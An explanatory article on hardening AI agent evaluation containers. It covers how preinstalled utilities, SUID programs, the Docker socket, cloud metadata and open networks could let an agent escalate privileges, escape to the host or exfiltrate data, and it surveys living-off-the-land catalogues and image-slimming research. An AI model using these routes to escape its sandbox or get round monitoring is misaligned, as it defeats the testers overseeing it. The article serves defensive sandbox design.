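# Preinstalled utilities and AI agent escapes from evaluation containers

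## What an evaluation container holds and what keeps an agent inside

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and browsing the web. Companies, government institutes and independent testers evaluate agents by giving them a task on a computer and checking the result. Testers don't know in advance which commands the model will choose, so they usually run agents in a container, a part of a Linux computer that the operating system isolates from the rest. The container already has ordinary programs in it when the agent starts, including a shell, a package manager and a script interpreter. The agent needs these programs for its work, but some can also help it gain permissions that nobody gave it, reach the computer outside the container, or send data out.

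Testers can remove such programs, limit what the agent may do with them, or leave them in place and strengthen the boundary around the container. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, similarly divides isolation into three axes: tooling (which tools the model has and whether it can execute code), host (whether it can escape to the machine running the container) and network (which outside systems it can contact).

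### How an evaluation runs

The harness, the software that manages the test, sends the model a description of the task, and the model outputs a command. The harness runs the command in the evaluation container and sends the printed output back to the model, which then outputs the next command. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or uses up its budget.

The model may have very few tools of its own. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether models can break out of containers. It gave each model two tools, one to run shell commands in the container and one to submit an answer. Terminus, the agent developed for Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks, gives the model only a terminal window, which the model controls by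 sending keystrokes. In both cases, nearly everything the agent can do comes from the programs in the container.

Evaluation frameworks differ in which parts of this loop run inside the container. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation framework, stays outside and passes commands in. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for this part of Inspect, cautions that only the work a tool explicitly requests through the sandbox interface happens in the container. The rest of the tool's code runs in the evaluation process, outside the container, so a web search tool can reach the internet even when the container has no network access. Terminal-Bench also supports the opposite arrangement, in which the tester installs the agent software in the task's container. That container needs some network access because the agent has to contact its model from there.

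### What the image contains and why

Every container starts from an image, the packaged file system that supplies its programs and data. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017), in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, advise that an image should hold only the executables and libraries the application requires, with the host's operating system kernel supplying everything else. That list is much harder to draw up for an agent than for a database or a web shop, because the agent's tasks resemble a software engineer's everyday work. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists compiling code, training models, configuring systems and debugging environments as typical Terminal-Bench tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, adds that the tasks commonly require the agent to install tools as well as use them.

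So each class of preinstalled utility has an innocent reason to be there:

- The shell interprets typed commands. Most agents do all their work through it.
- Script interpreters, such as Python's, run the programs an agent writes. In many tasks such a program is the thing the tester asked for.
- A compiler turns source code into executable programs, which any task that builds software needs.
- A package manager downloads and installs further software, and saves the tester from having to foresee every library.
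- Network clients fetch files and datasets, or check that a server the agent has just configured responds.
- Version control retrieves source code and records changes to it. Coding tasks often begin from an existing repository.
- A browser is less common. Testers include one when the task involves websites or a graphical interface.

If a tester supplies no configuration, Inspect starts the container from the official Python 3.12 image for Debian, a general-purpose Linux distribution. The publisher can release a newer version of that image under the same label, so two runs of the same evaluation, months apart, may have different programs in their containers. To prevent this, UK AISI pins the image by its digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents, and updates the digest deliberately.

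Terminal-Bench accepts only images based on Debian or Ubuntu. Its guide for task writers, *Tasks*, tells anyone using a custom image to use the package manager to install a terminal multiplexer, which manages terminal sessions, and a session recorder. It also tells them to leave the scoring tests out of the image. The harness copies the tests in after the agent has finished, which keeps them away from the agent while it works. A script then installs the software the tests depend on, so a tester who cuts the container off from every source of packages will break the default scoring step.

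Some utilities are installed more for the harness than for the agent. Inspect can read files out of a Docker container only if the container has a shell, a timeout utility and an archiving program. Inspect also injects its own helper programs for certain tools. To find out what an agent can use, a tester therefore has to examine the running container, because the image's build file gives an incomplete list.

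### The boundary, piece by piece

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files, devices and network connections, which programs access through requests known as system calls. All the containers on a host share its kernel. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 2* (2023) describes containers as just Linux processes (running programs) with several layers of isolation around them. The kernel provides most of this isolation, so a flaw in the kernel can undo it.

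Namespaces are the first layer. Each one gives a process its own view of one kind of resource. *MID-015*, an entry in a catalogue of security measures by the American research organisation MITRE, lists a container's separate file system, network stack, process numbers and user numbers. A process in one container cannot see the processes in another or on the host. The container software also sets up control groups, which limit memory and processor use. They stop one container from using up what the others need, but they do not protect data. Namespaces do not separate the system date or the kernel's store of keys, according to the documentation from Docker, the company behind the best-known container software, so other layers have to protect them.

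According to Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, processes run by the superuser, called root, bypass all the kernel's permission checks on traditional Unix systems, while other processes are subject to them. Linux has since divided root's power into separate units called Linux capabilities, which an operator can grant one at a time. For example, a web server that needs a low-numbered network port can have only the Linux capability for that. Docker starts containers with a short list of Linux capabilities and drops the others, so root in a default container cannot, for instance, load a module into the kernel. An operator can add Linux capabilities back, but each one makes the container less secure.

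Linux user namespaces can map root in a container to an unprivileged account on the host. Docker supports this mapping but leaves it off by default. Without it, a root process that gets past the other layers is also root on the host.

Docker calls its containers "quite secure" by default, especially when the processes in them run as non-root users. UK AISI warns testers not to rely on a non-root account to contain an adversarial model, since a capable one may obtain root in its container. These positions are compatible because Docker is mainly addressing people who run services they chose themselves, while UK AISI is considering a program that may look for weaknesses. A non-root account takes little effort to set up and gives the agent an extra step to overcome, so it is worth using as long as it isn't the only safeguard.

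The system-call filter, which Linux calls seccomp, refuses certain requests regardless of which account or program makes them. Docker's default filter is an allowlist that in effect disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls, and a program that tries one of them receives a permission error. Docker describes the filter as "moderately protective" because it also has to keep most applications working. The preinstalled utility for attaching file systems is useless to an agent if the kernel refuses to attach new ones. Where the kernel allows it, an agent can still attach them after the utility is deleted, using any other program that can make the same call.

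Operators also weaken a container's isolation on purpose, for example by mounting a host directory in it to share data. Inspect blocks mounts that let a Docker container write to the host, because an agent could use one to change the configuration from which later containers start and so give them more privileges than the tester intended. Read-only mounts are still allowed. UK AISI points out that these checks cover only mounts, and that an agent can still gain access to the host through privileged containers, host devices or the Docker control socket. Users send commands to Docker's background service through this socket. The service normally runs as root and can share any host directory with a new container, so anyone who controls the socket effectively controls the machine, and an evaluation container should not have access to it.

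Network rules are the easiest part of the boundary to lose by accident. The configuration that Inspect generates turns off the container's network, but a custom configuration replaces it entirely, and Docker's configuration format defaults to a network with outbound internet access. A tester who only wants to raise the memory limit can therefore connect the agent to the internet without noticing. Repeating the no-network setting in every custom configuration prevents this. If several containers need to communicate, an internal network can connect them without outside access.

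Unlike a container, a virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, gives it simulated hardware, and the agent's system calls go to the virtual machine's kernel instead of the host's. MITRE considers containers the weaker form of isolation because an operating system kernel typically exposes more to attack than a hypervisor does, but containers run with less overhead. Marchand and colleagues combined the two by placing each of their test containers inside a virtual machine, so that a model that broke out of the container was still inside the virtual machine.

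### Privilege escalation, escape and exfiltration

Press accounts of agents "breaking out" can refer to quite different events, and the difference decides which defence would have helped.

Privilege escalation means gaining rights that the agent's account was not given, typically by becoming root. It can happen entirely inside the container. Escape means reaching the host or another system from inside the container against the operator's intent. Docker blocks some system calls to prevent escalation and others to prevent escape. It blocks programs from opening a connection to the kernel's cryptographic functions because a flaw there, CVE-2026-31431, allowed privilege escalation within a container. It also blocks a kernel interface for fast input and output because flaws there allowed processes to break out. In SandboxEscapeBench, becoming root in the container does not count as success, since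 the agent is root from the start in most tasks. Marchand and colleagues count a success only when the model reads a file on the host that lies outside all of the container's namespaces. Escalation still matters in real environments because some routes to the host require root's Linux capabilities.

Exfiltration, moving data out without permission, may require neither. If the container has internet access, an agent with an ordinary account and an ordinary network client can send out any file it can read, even if every layer of the kernel's isolation works as intended. Anthropic tells users of its Claude coding agent that any set-up that allows egress, or outgoing network traffic, can leak data the agent can read. It adds that isolation does not change what goes to the model, so the model's provider receives the files the agent reads with or without a sandbox. Restricting egress and keeping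 secrets out of the container would help with these problems, but a stronger kernel boundary would not.

Benchmark designers have started to score these outcomes separately. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* has eight challenges on breaking out of Docker containers, three on getting data past network filters and four on finding planted credentials. SandboxEval, covered in the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), tests an evaluation framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access.

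### Code execution by design

An intruder attacking a web server must first find a flaw or a stolen password that lets them run commands on it, and much security work goes into preventing that step. An agent under evaluation can already run commands inside its container. Marchand and colleagues write that this code execution is "granted by design" and that the remaining question is whether the agent can get out of the sandbox. Their benchmark is harsher than most evaluations in other respects, since the agent knows that escape is the goal and nobody is monitoring it, but any agent with a shell starts with the same access.

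The standard advice on preinstalled utilities is harder to apply to an agent's container and may achieve less there. MITRE recommends stripping a container's file system down to the bare minimum its applications need, but an agent's needs depend on what the model runs next, and UK AISI observes that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need. Removing a utility can also hinder an agent less than an intruder. An intruder with a weak foothold on a server may have no easy way to replace a missing program, while an agent with a script interpreter can try to write a substitute, and one with a package manager and a network connection can install the original.

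## What the catalogues of abused system tools show about which utilities matter

Intruders who break into a computer often find most of the tools they need already installed. Security researchers call using these tools living off the land. Two public catalogues list programs that can be used this way, GTFOBins for Linux and other Unix-like systems and LOLBAS for Windows. Testers can't delete every program that intruders are known to misuse, because that would include the shell and the script interpreter an agent works with. But the catalogues also record the conditions under which a program becomes useful to an attacker, and those conditions apply to evaluation containers much better than the list of names does.

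### Where the term came from

The term in this sense goes back to *Living Off the Land* (Campbell and Graeber, 2013), a talk given in September 2013 at DerbyCon, an American security conference. The talk addressed penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Both speakers had worked on government red teams, which play the attacker in exercises. They described security products and active administrators as the two big obstacles on long assignments. Antivirus software, intrusion prevention systems and application allowlists (which let only approved programs run) could all expose the testers' tools. The easiest way to hide, they said, was to use the programs Microsoft already supplied with Windows, because administrators knew them well.

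Campbell and Graeber promised their audience ways to bypass antivirus software and allowlists, gain privileges, record keystrokes and move to other machines, all without adding a program file. Their methods still brought in new code, because they relied on PowerSploit, a collection of attack scripts for PowerShell, the script interpreter that comes with Windows. Living off the land has therefore included running new code in a preinstalled interpreter from the start, as agents do in their ordinary work.

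Concealment remained the main reason for using preinstalled tools. The abstract of *Living Off the Land 2* (2016), a follow-up talk at DerbyCon, describes the aim as getting by mostly with the tools in the target environment in order to remain hidden. The speaker recommended the same habit to defenders, so that they leave few traces on a machine that an intruder may be watching. *Living off the Local Model* (2026), a paper on the abuse of language models that come with web browsers, also says that the activity blends into normal operations and leaves no new files to set off security products. *ProblemChild* (2020), a paper on detecting unusual chains of programs, adds that abusing a native program involves no exploit. Antivirus software therefore has no malicious file or exploit to recognise.

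### What GTFOBins and LOLBAS record

The maintainers of GTFOBins define it as a curated list of Unix-like executables that can get around local security restrictions in "misconfigured systems". This wording places the fault in how the computer was set up rather than in the programs. *gtfo*, a search tool for both catalogues, credits GTFOBins to two developers with the handles norbemi and cyrus_and. The project first appeared in 2018, and more than 13,000 GitHub users had starred it by June 2026, according to GitPedia's *GTFOBins.github.io*, an automatic copy of its front page.

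The April 2026 version of the list has about 30 entries for programs whose names begin with A, including archiving programs and a spelling checker as well as administrators' tools. Each entry states which functions the program offers an attacker. These may include opening an interactive shell, running single commands, and reading, writing, uploading or downloading files. Some programs can connect a shell to a remote attacker, either by calling out or by waiting for a connection. Others can load an outside code library, or change another program's permissions so that it runs with more rights.

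GTFOBins then records the privilege under which each function works, in four contexts:

- Unprivileged: any ordinary account can use the function.
- Sudo: the user starts the program through sudo, a utility that lets permitted users run programs as another account, usually root. The function works with root's rights because the program doesn't give them up.
- SUID: the program file has the SUID bit, a mark that makes it run with the rights of the file's owner no matter who starts it. If root owns the file, the function works with root's rights, again because the program keeps them.
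- Capabilities: an administrator has attached certain Linux capabilities to the program file, and the function bypasses the kernel's usual permission checks.

The context in which a program runs often matters more than its function. In the unprivileged context, a program that displays the contents of a file lets an agent read only what the agent's account could already read, and dozens of other programs would do the same. If root owns that same program and its SUID bit is set, the agent can use it to read every file in the container, including ones that hold passwords.

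The maintainers of LOLBAS want to document every program, script and code library that an attacker could use to live off the land on Windows. *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)*, the project's introduction, sets two main conditions for inclusion. Microsoft must have signed the file, and the file must have extra "unexpected" functionality. The maintainers do not find intended uses interesting to document, except for ways around application allowlists. Each entry lists its contributor, a category, the privileges the attacker needs, the affected versions of Windows and a number from ATT&CK, MITRE's public classification of attackers' techniques.

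The Windows catalogue largely covers files that Windows and its security products treat as safe because they carry Microsoft's signature. An attacker benefits when such a file can also run someone else's code. Evaluation containers rarely have an equivalent, since nothing in them usually checks signatures before a program starts. The four contexts in GTFOBins describe how Linux itself assigns rights, so a tester can check an image for all four.

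### How often malware uses native programs

*Survivalism*, published in 2021 by Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, was the first large-scale measurement of living off the land by Windows malware. The researchers collected 31,805,549 samples in nine datasets and obtained behavioural reports on about 16 million of them from VirusTotal, a service that runs suspicious files in an isolated environment and records what they do. They searched these reports for the names of programs native to Windows and of signed administration tools that users often install, and counted each sample that ran at least one. They excluded program runs caused by the test environment and those without parameters, then used the parameters to work out what each remaining run was for.

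On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware samples used preinstalled system tools, ranging from 5.42% to 12.72% across datasets. The share was 26.26% in a set of samples from published reports on advanced persistent threats, the skilled and often state-sponsored groups that stay in a network for a long time. A few malware families accounted for much of the use, and many hardly used these tools.

Harmless software uses the same programs. Barr-Smith and colleagues found such use in only 2.05% of benign samples, but harmless software is far more common than malware. If one program in a hundred on a network were malicious and the study's rates held, about 96% of alarms triggered by any use of a native program would be false. The overlap is worst for proxied execution, where one program runs another's code. This was the most common purpose in both malicious and benign software. Antivirus companies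 told the researchers that false alarms kept them from writing stricter rules.

The team also tested ten popular antivirus products on up-to-date Windows 10 machines. Against each product, they used each of six native programs to start a connection that gave an outsider remote control. The products detected 4 of the 60 attempts at first. Nine months after the researchers disclosed their results, the products detected 25. When the researchers then changed the code they delivered but kept the native program and its parameters the same, 19 of the 25 blocked attempts succeeded. Many of the new rules had evidently matched the particular code instead of the way the native program was used.

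Less than 2% of the uses measured in the paper were non-standard functions, where an attacker relies on a side effect the program's makers didn't intend. The paper mentions this figure only among its limitations, but it is directly relevant to evaluation containers. In nearly all the other uses, malware used the native program for its normal purpose, such as changing a setting, stopping a service or listing the computers on a network. The surprising tricks that LOLBAS collects, though real, account for little of what malware does with native programs. Barr-Smith and colleagues contributed two Windows programs to LOLBAS themselves.

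The percentages don't apply to agents. They describe automated Windows malware, and the researchers left Linux to future work. They also left out human operators who type commands into a machine they have entered, which is the case most like an agent at a shell. The measure would also be useless to a tester, because it counts any sample that runs even one native program, which an agent does with its first command.

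### What the joint government guidance advises

Governments took up the subject after finding state-sponsored groups in important networks. In May 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) and its American and foreign partners warned that a group sponsored by China was using built-in network administration tools to evade detection. In February 2024, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave fuller advice in *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (CISA, 2024). The guidance draws on real intrusions and on tests by the agencies' own red teams. Defenders of the tested networks rarely noticed the red teams using native tools.

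The agencies warn that many organisations assume legitimate administrative tools are safe for everybody, so red teams often find them open to ordinary users who don't need them. But administrators do need them, and the agencies tell defenders not to block or limit native tools "indiscriminately". They recommend finding out who uses each tool and how, basing policy on that use, and raising an alarm when somebody departs from it.

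Much of the guidance concerns detection. Organisations should record activity in detail and send the records to a central place where an intruder cannot alter them. The location matters because an ordinary Linux user, for example, can edit the shell's command history but has no access to the system's audit records. Organisations should also establish a baseline of normal behaviour, because a single command seldom reveals an intruder. Rules that look for one exact command are easy to evade, since many programs accept several spellings of the same instruction.

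The hardening advice is shorter and more useful to someone building an image. For Linux and other Unix systems, CISA and its partners recommend checking the permissions on program files and reviewing the sudo rules, so that a careless entry doesn't give anyone root privileges. They also recommend auditing scheduled jobs, because attackers exploit those that run with elevated permissions. They say servers that don't need the internet should have no outbound access by default, and the others should reach only essential destinations. They advise allowing only the specific addresses a service needs, not a cloud provider's whole range, because attackers can rent space in that range too.

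The agencies don't claim that these measures are a complete solution, and they wrote their advice for organisations with regular staff and habits. An evaluation has no baseline of normal activity. One task may require an agent to compile a web server and the next to recover a damaged database, so unusual commands are routine. The hardening measures don't depend on a baseline, and they suit a container better than an office network because a tester can build the image from scratch and nobody's daily work depends on an old exception.

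In July 2026, the Australian government's online edition of the guidance, CISA (2024), still listed its last update as February 2024, but the American agencies have since published guidance on AI directly. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), published on October 16, 2026, describes voluntary guidance led by CISA and the National Security Agency. The guidance urges developers of the most advanced models to harden the sandboxes they use for testing. Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on that subject.

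CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of November 30, covers attackers who use language models to automate intrusions. The agency had responded to numerous such incidents in the United States, and it found that these systems increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change the techniques or the weaknesses they target. This finding is some evidence that a catalogue of human attackers' methods still describes what an automated attacker will try. CISA continues to advise giving every account and process only the permissions it needs.

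### A program lends only the access it already has

The programs in these catalogues almost always work as their makers intended, but for a user the makers did not have in mind. They can give that user only the privileges they already hold or a channel already open to them. For example, an interpreter running under an ordinary account cannot read files that only root can read, and a download program cannot download anything in a container without a network connection.

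*Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (2024) studies reverse shells, which are connections that a compromised Linux machine opens to an attacker, who then controls it remotely. At least 30 legitimate Linux applications can open one, and tools exist that generate new variants, so detection rules for single programs fall short. Removing or monitoring all of these programs would take a long time, and a defender might still miss some. But they all need outbound network access, so a container without it blocks every one of these connections.

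CISA and its partners point out that software defects and insecure default settings often make living off the land possible, and ask manufacturers to fix them. A bug in a privilege-switching program, for instance, could give root's rights to a user whom the rules exclude, even when the tester has configured everything correctly. Updates therefore matter most for programs that run with more rights than the agent. A similar bug in a text viewer that runs under the agent's own account would usually gain the agent nothing, since the agent can already run any code it likes with the same rights.

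### Three groups of utilities

Utilities in an evaluation container fall into three groups by what they give an agent: authority, a channel to other systems, or the ability to run arbitrary code.

**Programs that carry authority** let an agent act with rights its account doesn't have. They include privilege-switching programs such as sudo and any other program with the SUID bit or Linux capabilities. They also include schedulers that run jobs as root, if the agent can edit those jobs.

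If the agent is already root in its container, as in most SandboxEscapeBench tasks, these programs add nothing inside it. A utility then matters if it can use authority that reaches beyond the container. The clearest example is the client of a container service, an ordinary program that can control the host only if it can reach the service's control socket. Cloud providers' command-line clients similarly depend on the credentials they find. CISA and its partners warn that programs on a rented cloud machine can often obtain credentials, without logging in, from the provider's metadata service, an internal address that gives a machine information about itself. An evaluation container on such a machine may be able to reach that address even if the tester put no password in the image.

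**Programs that open a channel** include network clients, remote-login programs, version control, browsers and package managers. They are harmless if the container has no network connection. If it can reach the whole internet, all of them can bring in software and most can also send files out. If it can reach only some sites, the risk depends on which ones. For example, an agent can send data out through a permitted site that accepts uploads, even if the tester allowed the site only for downloads.

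Package managers need extra care because they combine all three kinds of risk. They contact a server, often run scripts from the packages they install, and commonly do so as root. Many testers use a package mirror, an internal server that supplies packages so that containers needn't contact the internet. But containers can reach the mirror, which has its own software and connections, and a mirror was involved in the OpenAI incident of 2026.

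**Programs that run arbitrary code** include shells, script interpreters and compilers. CISA and its partners note that interpreters are common on Unix and Windows systems and often have excessive permissions. They also list some text editors and archiving programs that can start other programs, and these belong in the group too. An agent can use such utilities to replace a missing file viewer or network client with a short script, but the utilities don't themselves give it new permissions or connections.

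That flexibility has a limit, which helps a tester decide what to remove first. An agent can reproduce what a program does, but not the rights that an administrator attached to the program's file. If an ordinary user copies a program that has root's SUID bit, the copy belongs to that user and doesn't carry root's rights. Removing an unneeded program that carries such rights therefore takes away something the agent can't replace. Removing a network client takes away much less if the network stays open and the image still has an interpreter, because the agent can write another client. Removing the interpreter does restrict the agent, but in many tasks the agent needs it to do the work.

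The table applies this to the kinds of program a tester is likely to find in an image. The fixes assume that the task can work without the dangerous condition, which is usually easier to arrange than making it work without the program.

| Class of utility | Group | Legitimate use | Condition that makes it dangerous | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege-switching programs | Authority | Running administrative steps from an ordinary account | The rules let the agent's account run general-purpose programs as root | Do the privileged set-up before the agent starts and remove the program, or limit the rules to exact steps |
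| Other programs with the SUID bit or attached Linux capabilities | Authority | Letting users do one privileged thing, such as changing a password | The program can also read or write other files, or start programs, without giving up its rights | Clear the bit and the Linux capabilities; turn on the kernel setting that stops programs from gaining rights when they start |
| Schedulers and service managers | Authority | Running maintenance jobs and keeping services up | A job runs as root and the agent can edit the job or a file it uses | Let only root write to those files, or leave the scheduler out |
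| Container-service clients | Authority | Building and starting containers | The container has access to the service's control socket | Keep the socket out; run tasks that need containers in a virtual machine with a separate service |
| Cloud providers' clients | Authority and channel | Managing storage and rented machines | Credentials are in the container, or it can reach the metadata service | Remove the credentials and block the metadata service |
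| Disk and device tools | Authority | Attaching file systems and examining hardware | The operator has added Linux capabilities or shared host devices | Drop the Linux capabilities and stop sharing the devices |
| Network clients | Channel | Fetching data and testing servers | The container has a route to systems outside the task | Turn the network off, or allow only named destinations |
| Remote-login and file-copying programs | Channel | Administering other machines | A key or password is in the container and another machine accepts it | Remove keys and passwords; block connections between machines |
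| Version control | Channel | Obtaining source code and recording changes | The agent can send changes to an outside server, or can read a stored access token | Supply a local copy of the code without tokens |
| Package managers | All three | Installing software | They can reach public servers, or a mirror that itself has wide access | Install packages when building the image, or use an isolated mirror with approved packages |
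| Browsers | Channel and code | Tasks that involve websites | The agent can visit any site, or the browser holds a logged-in session | Supply local copies of sites and a fresh browser profile |
| Shells and script interpreters | Code | Nearly all of an agent's work | The agent's account has excess rights or can read secrets | Use an ordinary account, drop Linux capabilities and keep secrets out |
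| Compilers | Code | Building software | The host's kernel has known flaws and the agent can reach them | Update the kernel and keep the system-call filter on; omit the compiler if the task builds nothing |
| File viewers, editors and archivers | Code, in some cases | Reading, changing and packing files | They run with root's rights, or secrets lie in readable files | Don't run them as root for the agent; keep secrets out |

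Testers can make most of the fixes without knowing what the agent will do. Most concern a permission, a credential or a connection, which the tester can inspect before the run starts. The fixes also rarely interfere with the task, since a task seldom depends on a readable password or on access to the host's container service.

### How agents differ from human intruders

Human attackers live off the land mainly to hide from defenders, to get past application allowlists and, as CISA and its partners add, to save the cost of developing their own tools. All three reasons are weaker for an agent under evaluation.

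Many evaluation containers have neither the antivirus software nor the suspicious administrators that an intruder in a company network has to consider. An agent in one of these containers gains nothing from looking like an administrator, and a program it wrote itself works as well as one that came with the image.

Allowlists lose much of their purpose for a similar reason. An allowlist controls which program files may start, so an intruder uses a trusted file to run code that the list would otherwise block. An agent doesn't need this workaround, because the tester has already approved an interpreter that runs whatever code the agent writes. The allowlist could still stop the agent from starting other program files, but a script in the interpreter can often do what those programs do.

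A human attacker who builds a custom tool spends time on it and risks exposing it on first use, while an agent routinely writes programs.

An agent's situation is more like an intruder's when the tester adds controls. If a harness refuses commands on a forbidden list, an agent trying to run one of them is in much the same position as an intruder facing an allowlist. GTFOBins includes many programs with overlapping functions, so a forbidden list can leave out many substitutes. Both catalogues have been public since 2018, so current models were very likely trained on them and wouldn't need to look anything up. Preinstalled programs are also more valuable in a container without internet access, because the agent can't download replacements and must write them or do without.

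Monitoring also makes concealment relevant again. A harness records every command the model sends, which gives a tester a better starting point than most companies have. But if the agent runs a script, the record may show only that the script started, and not which files and connections it opened. CISA and its partners recommend collecting system-level logs where an intruder cannot change them. For an evaluation, that means on the host or another machine, because an agent with root privileges could alter any log kept inside its own container.

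## Remove what the task does not need

The simplest way to keep an agent from using a program is to leave it out of the image. Security guidance for ordinary containers has recommended this for years, and several companies offer images with nearly everything removed.

### The case for small images

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the final version of SP 800-190, the US government's main guide to container security, in September 2017 (NIST, 2017). Chainguard, a company that sells minimal images, says NIST has no plans to update it. The NIST bulletin by Chandramouli and colleagues gives the basic rule of including only what the application requires.

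The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes the CIS Docker Benchmark, a list of recommended settings that auditors can check one by one. The security company Tenable reproduces the wording of version 1.7.0, which CIS (2024) published in July 2024: "You should not install anything within the container that is not required." CIS reasons that unnecessary software increases the attack surface, which is everything an attacker could try to exploit. It suggests starting from a very small base, such as BusyBox or Alpine, instead of a standard Debian, CentOS or Red Hat image. In August 2025, CIS (2025) released version 1.8.0 with 27 updated recommendations, checks and fixes.

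Another item in the benchmark covers programs with the SUID bit or the similar setgid bit, which gives a program the rights of the file's group instead of its owner. Tenable's *4.8 Ensure setuid and setgid permissions are removed in the images* gives the instruction from an older version: "Allow setuid and setgid permissions only on executables which need them." The compliance company iCompaas warns that clearing the bits can break programs that rely on them, so someone has to review each program. It adds that Docker doesn't clear the bits automatically.

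Amazon Web Services' *Infrastructure protection* recommends container images without a shell or a package manager, so that intruders cannot change the image or easily download software to help their attack. Ron (2026), in *How to Reduce Container Image Attack Surface*, sums up the aims as fewer exploitable vulnerabilities, fewer tools for an intruder who gets in, and less damage if one does.

Ron was writing for Minimus, which makes minimal images and advertises that one of its founders co-wrote SP 800-190. Much of the writing in favour of minimal images comes from companies that sell them. Their advice may still be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to check what researchers have measured.

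### How to build a minimal image

The usual method is a multi-stage build, in which a single build file describes two images and the tester keeps only the second.

1. The tester installs libraries and compiles the program in a full image, which has compilers and a package manager.
2. The tester chooses a much smaller base for the final image. The base can be completely empty, but iximiuz Labs' *What's Inside Distroless Container Images* lists what is then missing: standard directories, the certificates for secure connections, the files that define user accounts, shared code libraries and time zone data. Google's "distroless" project offers ready-made bases that fill these gaps without adding a shell or a package manager.
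3. The tester copies the finished program and the files it needs into the final image. As Chainguard explains, the build tools, temporary files and intermediate results stay behind in the first image.
4. The tester clears the SUID and setgid bits that the task doesn't need and names an ordinary user for the container to run as.
5. The tester starts the container with a read-only file system, plus a small writable directory if the program needs one. AWS points out that operators normally choose this setting when they start the container, but that builders have to design for it.

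The fourth step is easy to forget. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a paper on the security of software published with research, points out that a container runs as root if its build file names no user. The paper describes a case where this creates no vulnerability, because the container never processes anything an outsider controls. That exception doesn't apply to an evaluation container, where a model chooses the commands that run.

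A good image still leaves many security decisions to the tester. Docker sells hardened images that meet all but one of the CIS controls for images, and the exception requires a signing system Docker has retired. Docker's *CIS Benchmark* notes that customers remain responsible for the benchmark's controls on the host, the background service and the settings of the running container. For example, using the smallest image does not protect against a tester who mounts the Docker control socket in the container.

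### Slimming an existing image automatically

Building an image by hand requires knowing which files the program uses. Researchers have tried to identify these files automatically by watching the program run or by analysing its code.

Rastogi, Davidson and colleagues (2016) took the first approach in *Towards Least Privilege Containers with Cimplifier*. Their tool, Cimplifier, records the system calls a container makes during test runs, works out which files the container used and leaves out the rest. It shrank seven popular images by 58% to 95%. The image for the nginx web server went from 133 MB to 6 MB and no longer had a shell or any of the common Unix utilities. The researchers expected this to hinder an intruder but tested only size, speed and whether the software still worked.

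Cimplifier can also divide one container into several. In a wiki, for example, it moved the program that resizes uploaded pictures into its own container, since a malicious picture might exploit a flaw in that program. A small substitute in the original container forwards each request to the new container. A tester could likewise let an agent use a risky program that is kept outside the agent's container. The helper that receives the requests would itself need protection, because it runs as root in order to reproduce the caller's user and group.

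Later researchers found that slimming tools often break the software. In *The Cure is in the Cause*, Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2023) tried two of these tools on the 20 most downloaded application images on Docker Hub, the main public library of images. Cimplifier produced a working image for 7 of them and SlimToolKit, also known as Slim or DockerSlim, for 8. One cause was that both tools start monitoring only after the container has started, so they delete files the container reads during start-up.

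The researchers' own tool, BAFFS, works inside the file system. Whenever the container reads a file, BAFFS moves it to a separate layer, and at the end it discards whatever is left in the old layers. All 20 images worked afterwards and were 4% to 95% smaller. The researchers then slimmed each image again after watching it do only its most basic job. Eighteen could still do everything on the researchers' list, but a blogging program lost its site map and a web server could no longer list a directory. The study measured size and speed, but not security.

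Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An Effective Docker Image Slimming Approach*, describe a tool that searches the code of a JavaScript project and its dependencies for places where it runs a system command. The tool traces which command names can reach those places, keeps the matching programs and their libraries, and deletes other programs from the standard directories. The researchers tested it on 20 widely used projects, each with a full and a slim base image. Test results were unchanged for every project, and the images were up to 61.4% smaller. The tool Slim removed much more, but only two of the 20 projects still worked, and none did when the build file didn't specify which program to start. AWS recommends Slim for removing unneeded programs, so anyone who follows that advice should test the result thoroughly.

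Han and colleagues also counted the commands available in each image, citing NIST's advice to limit what a container can do. The full base image had 1,678 commands and the slim one had 878, so a tester can remove nearly half by choosing the slim version. The tool reduced these to averages of 498 and 224. The researchers call this a reduction in attack surface of 70.3% and 74.5%, but they did not try any attacks. They counted a program that prints a calendar the same as one that switches to root, so an image could lose three-quarters of its commands and keep the few that matter most. The reduced images also kept the JavaScript interpreter, which the projects needed to run.

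In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) studied 15 containers that trained, tuned or served machine-learning models. They used a modified Cimplifier to find the files each job needed, then scanned the rest for known vulnerabilities, which are flaws listed in public databases. The unused files made up as much as 80% of a container's size and accounted for 66% to 99% of its known vulnerabilities. Machine-learning packages took up most of the unused space, but most of the vulnerabilities were in general-purpose packages, so a tester who deletes only the largest files would leave most of the known flaws in place.

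The researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit the flaws, so these percentages don't measure the share of attacks that slimming prevents. Many flaws matter only if the program handles data from an attacker or runs with more rights than the attacker has.

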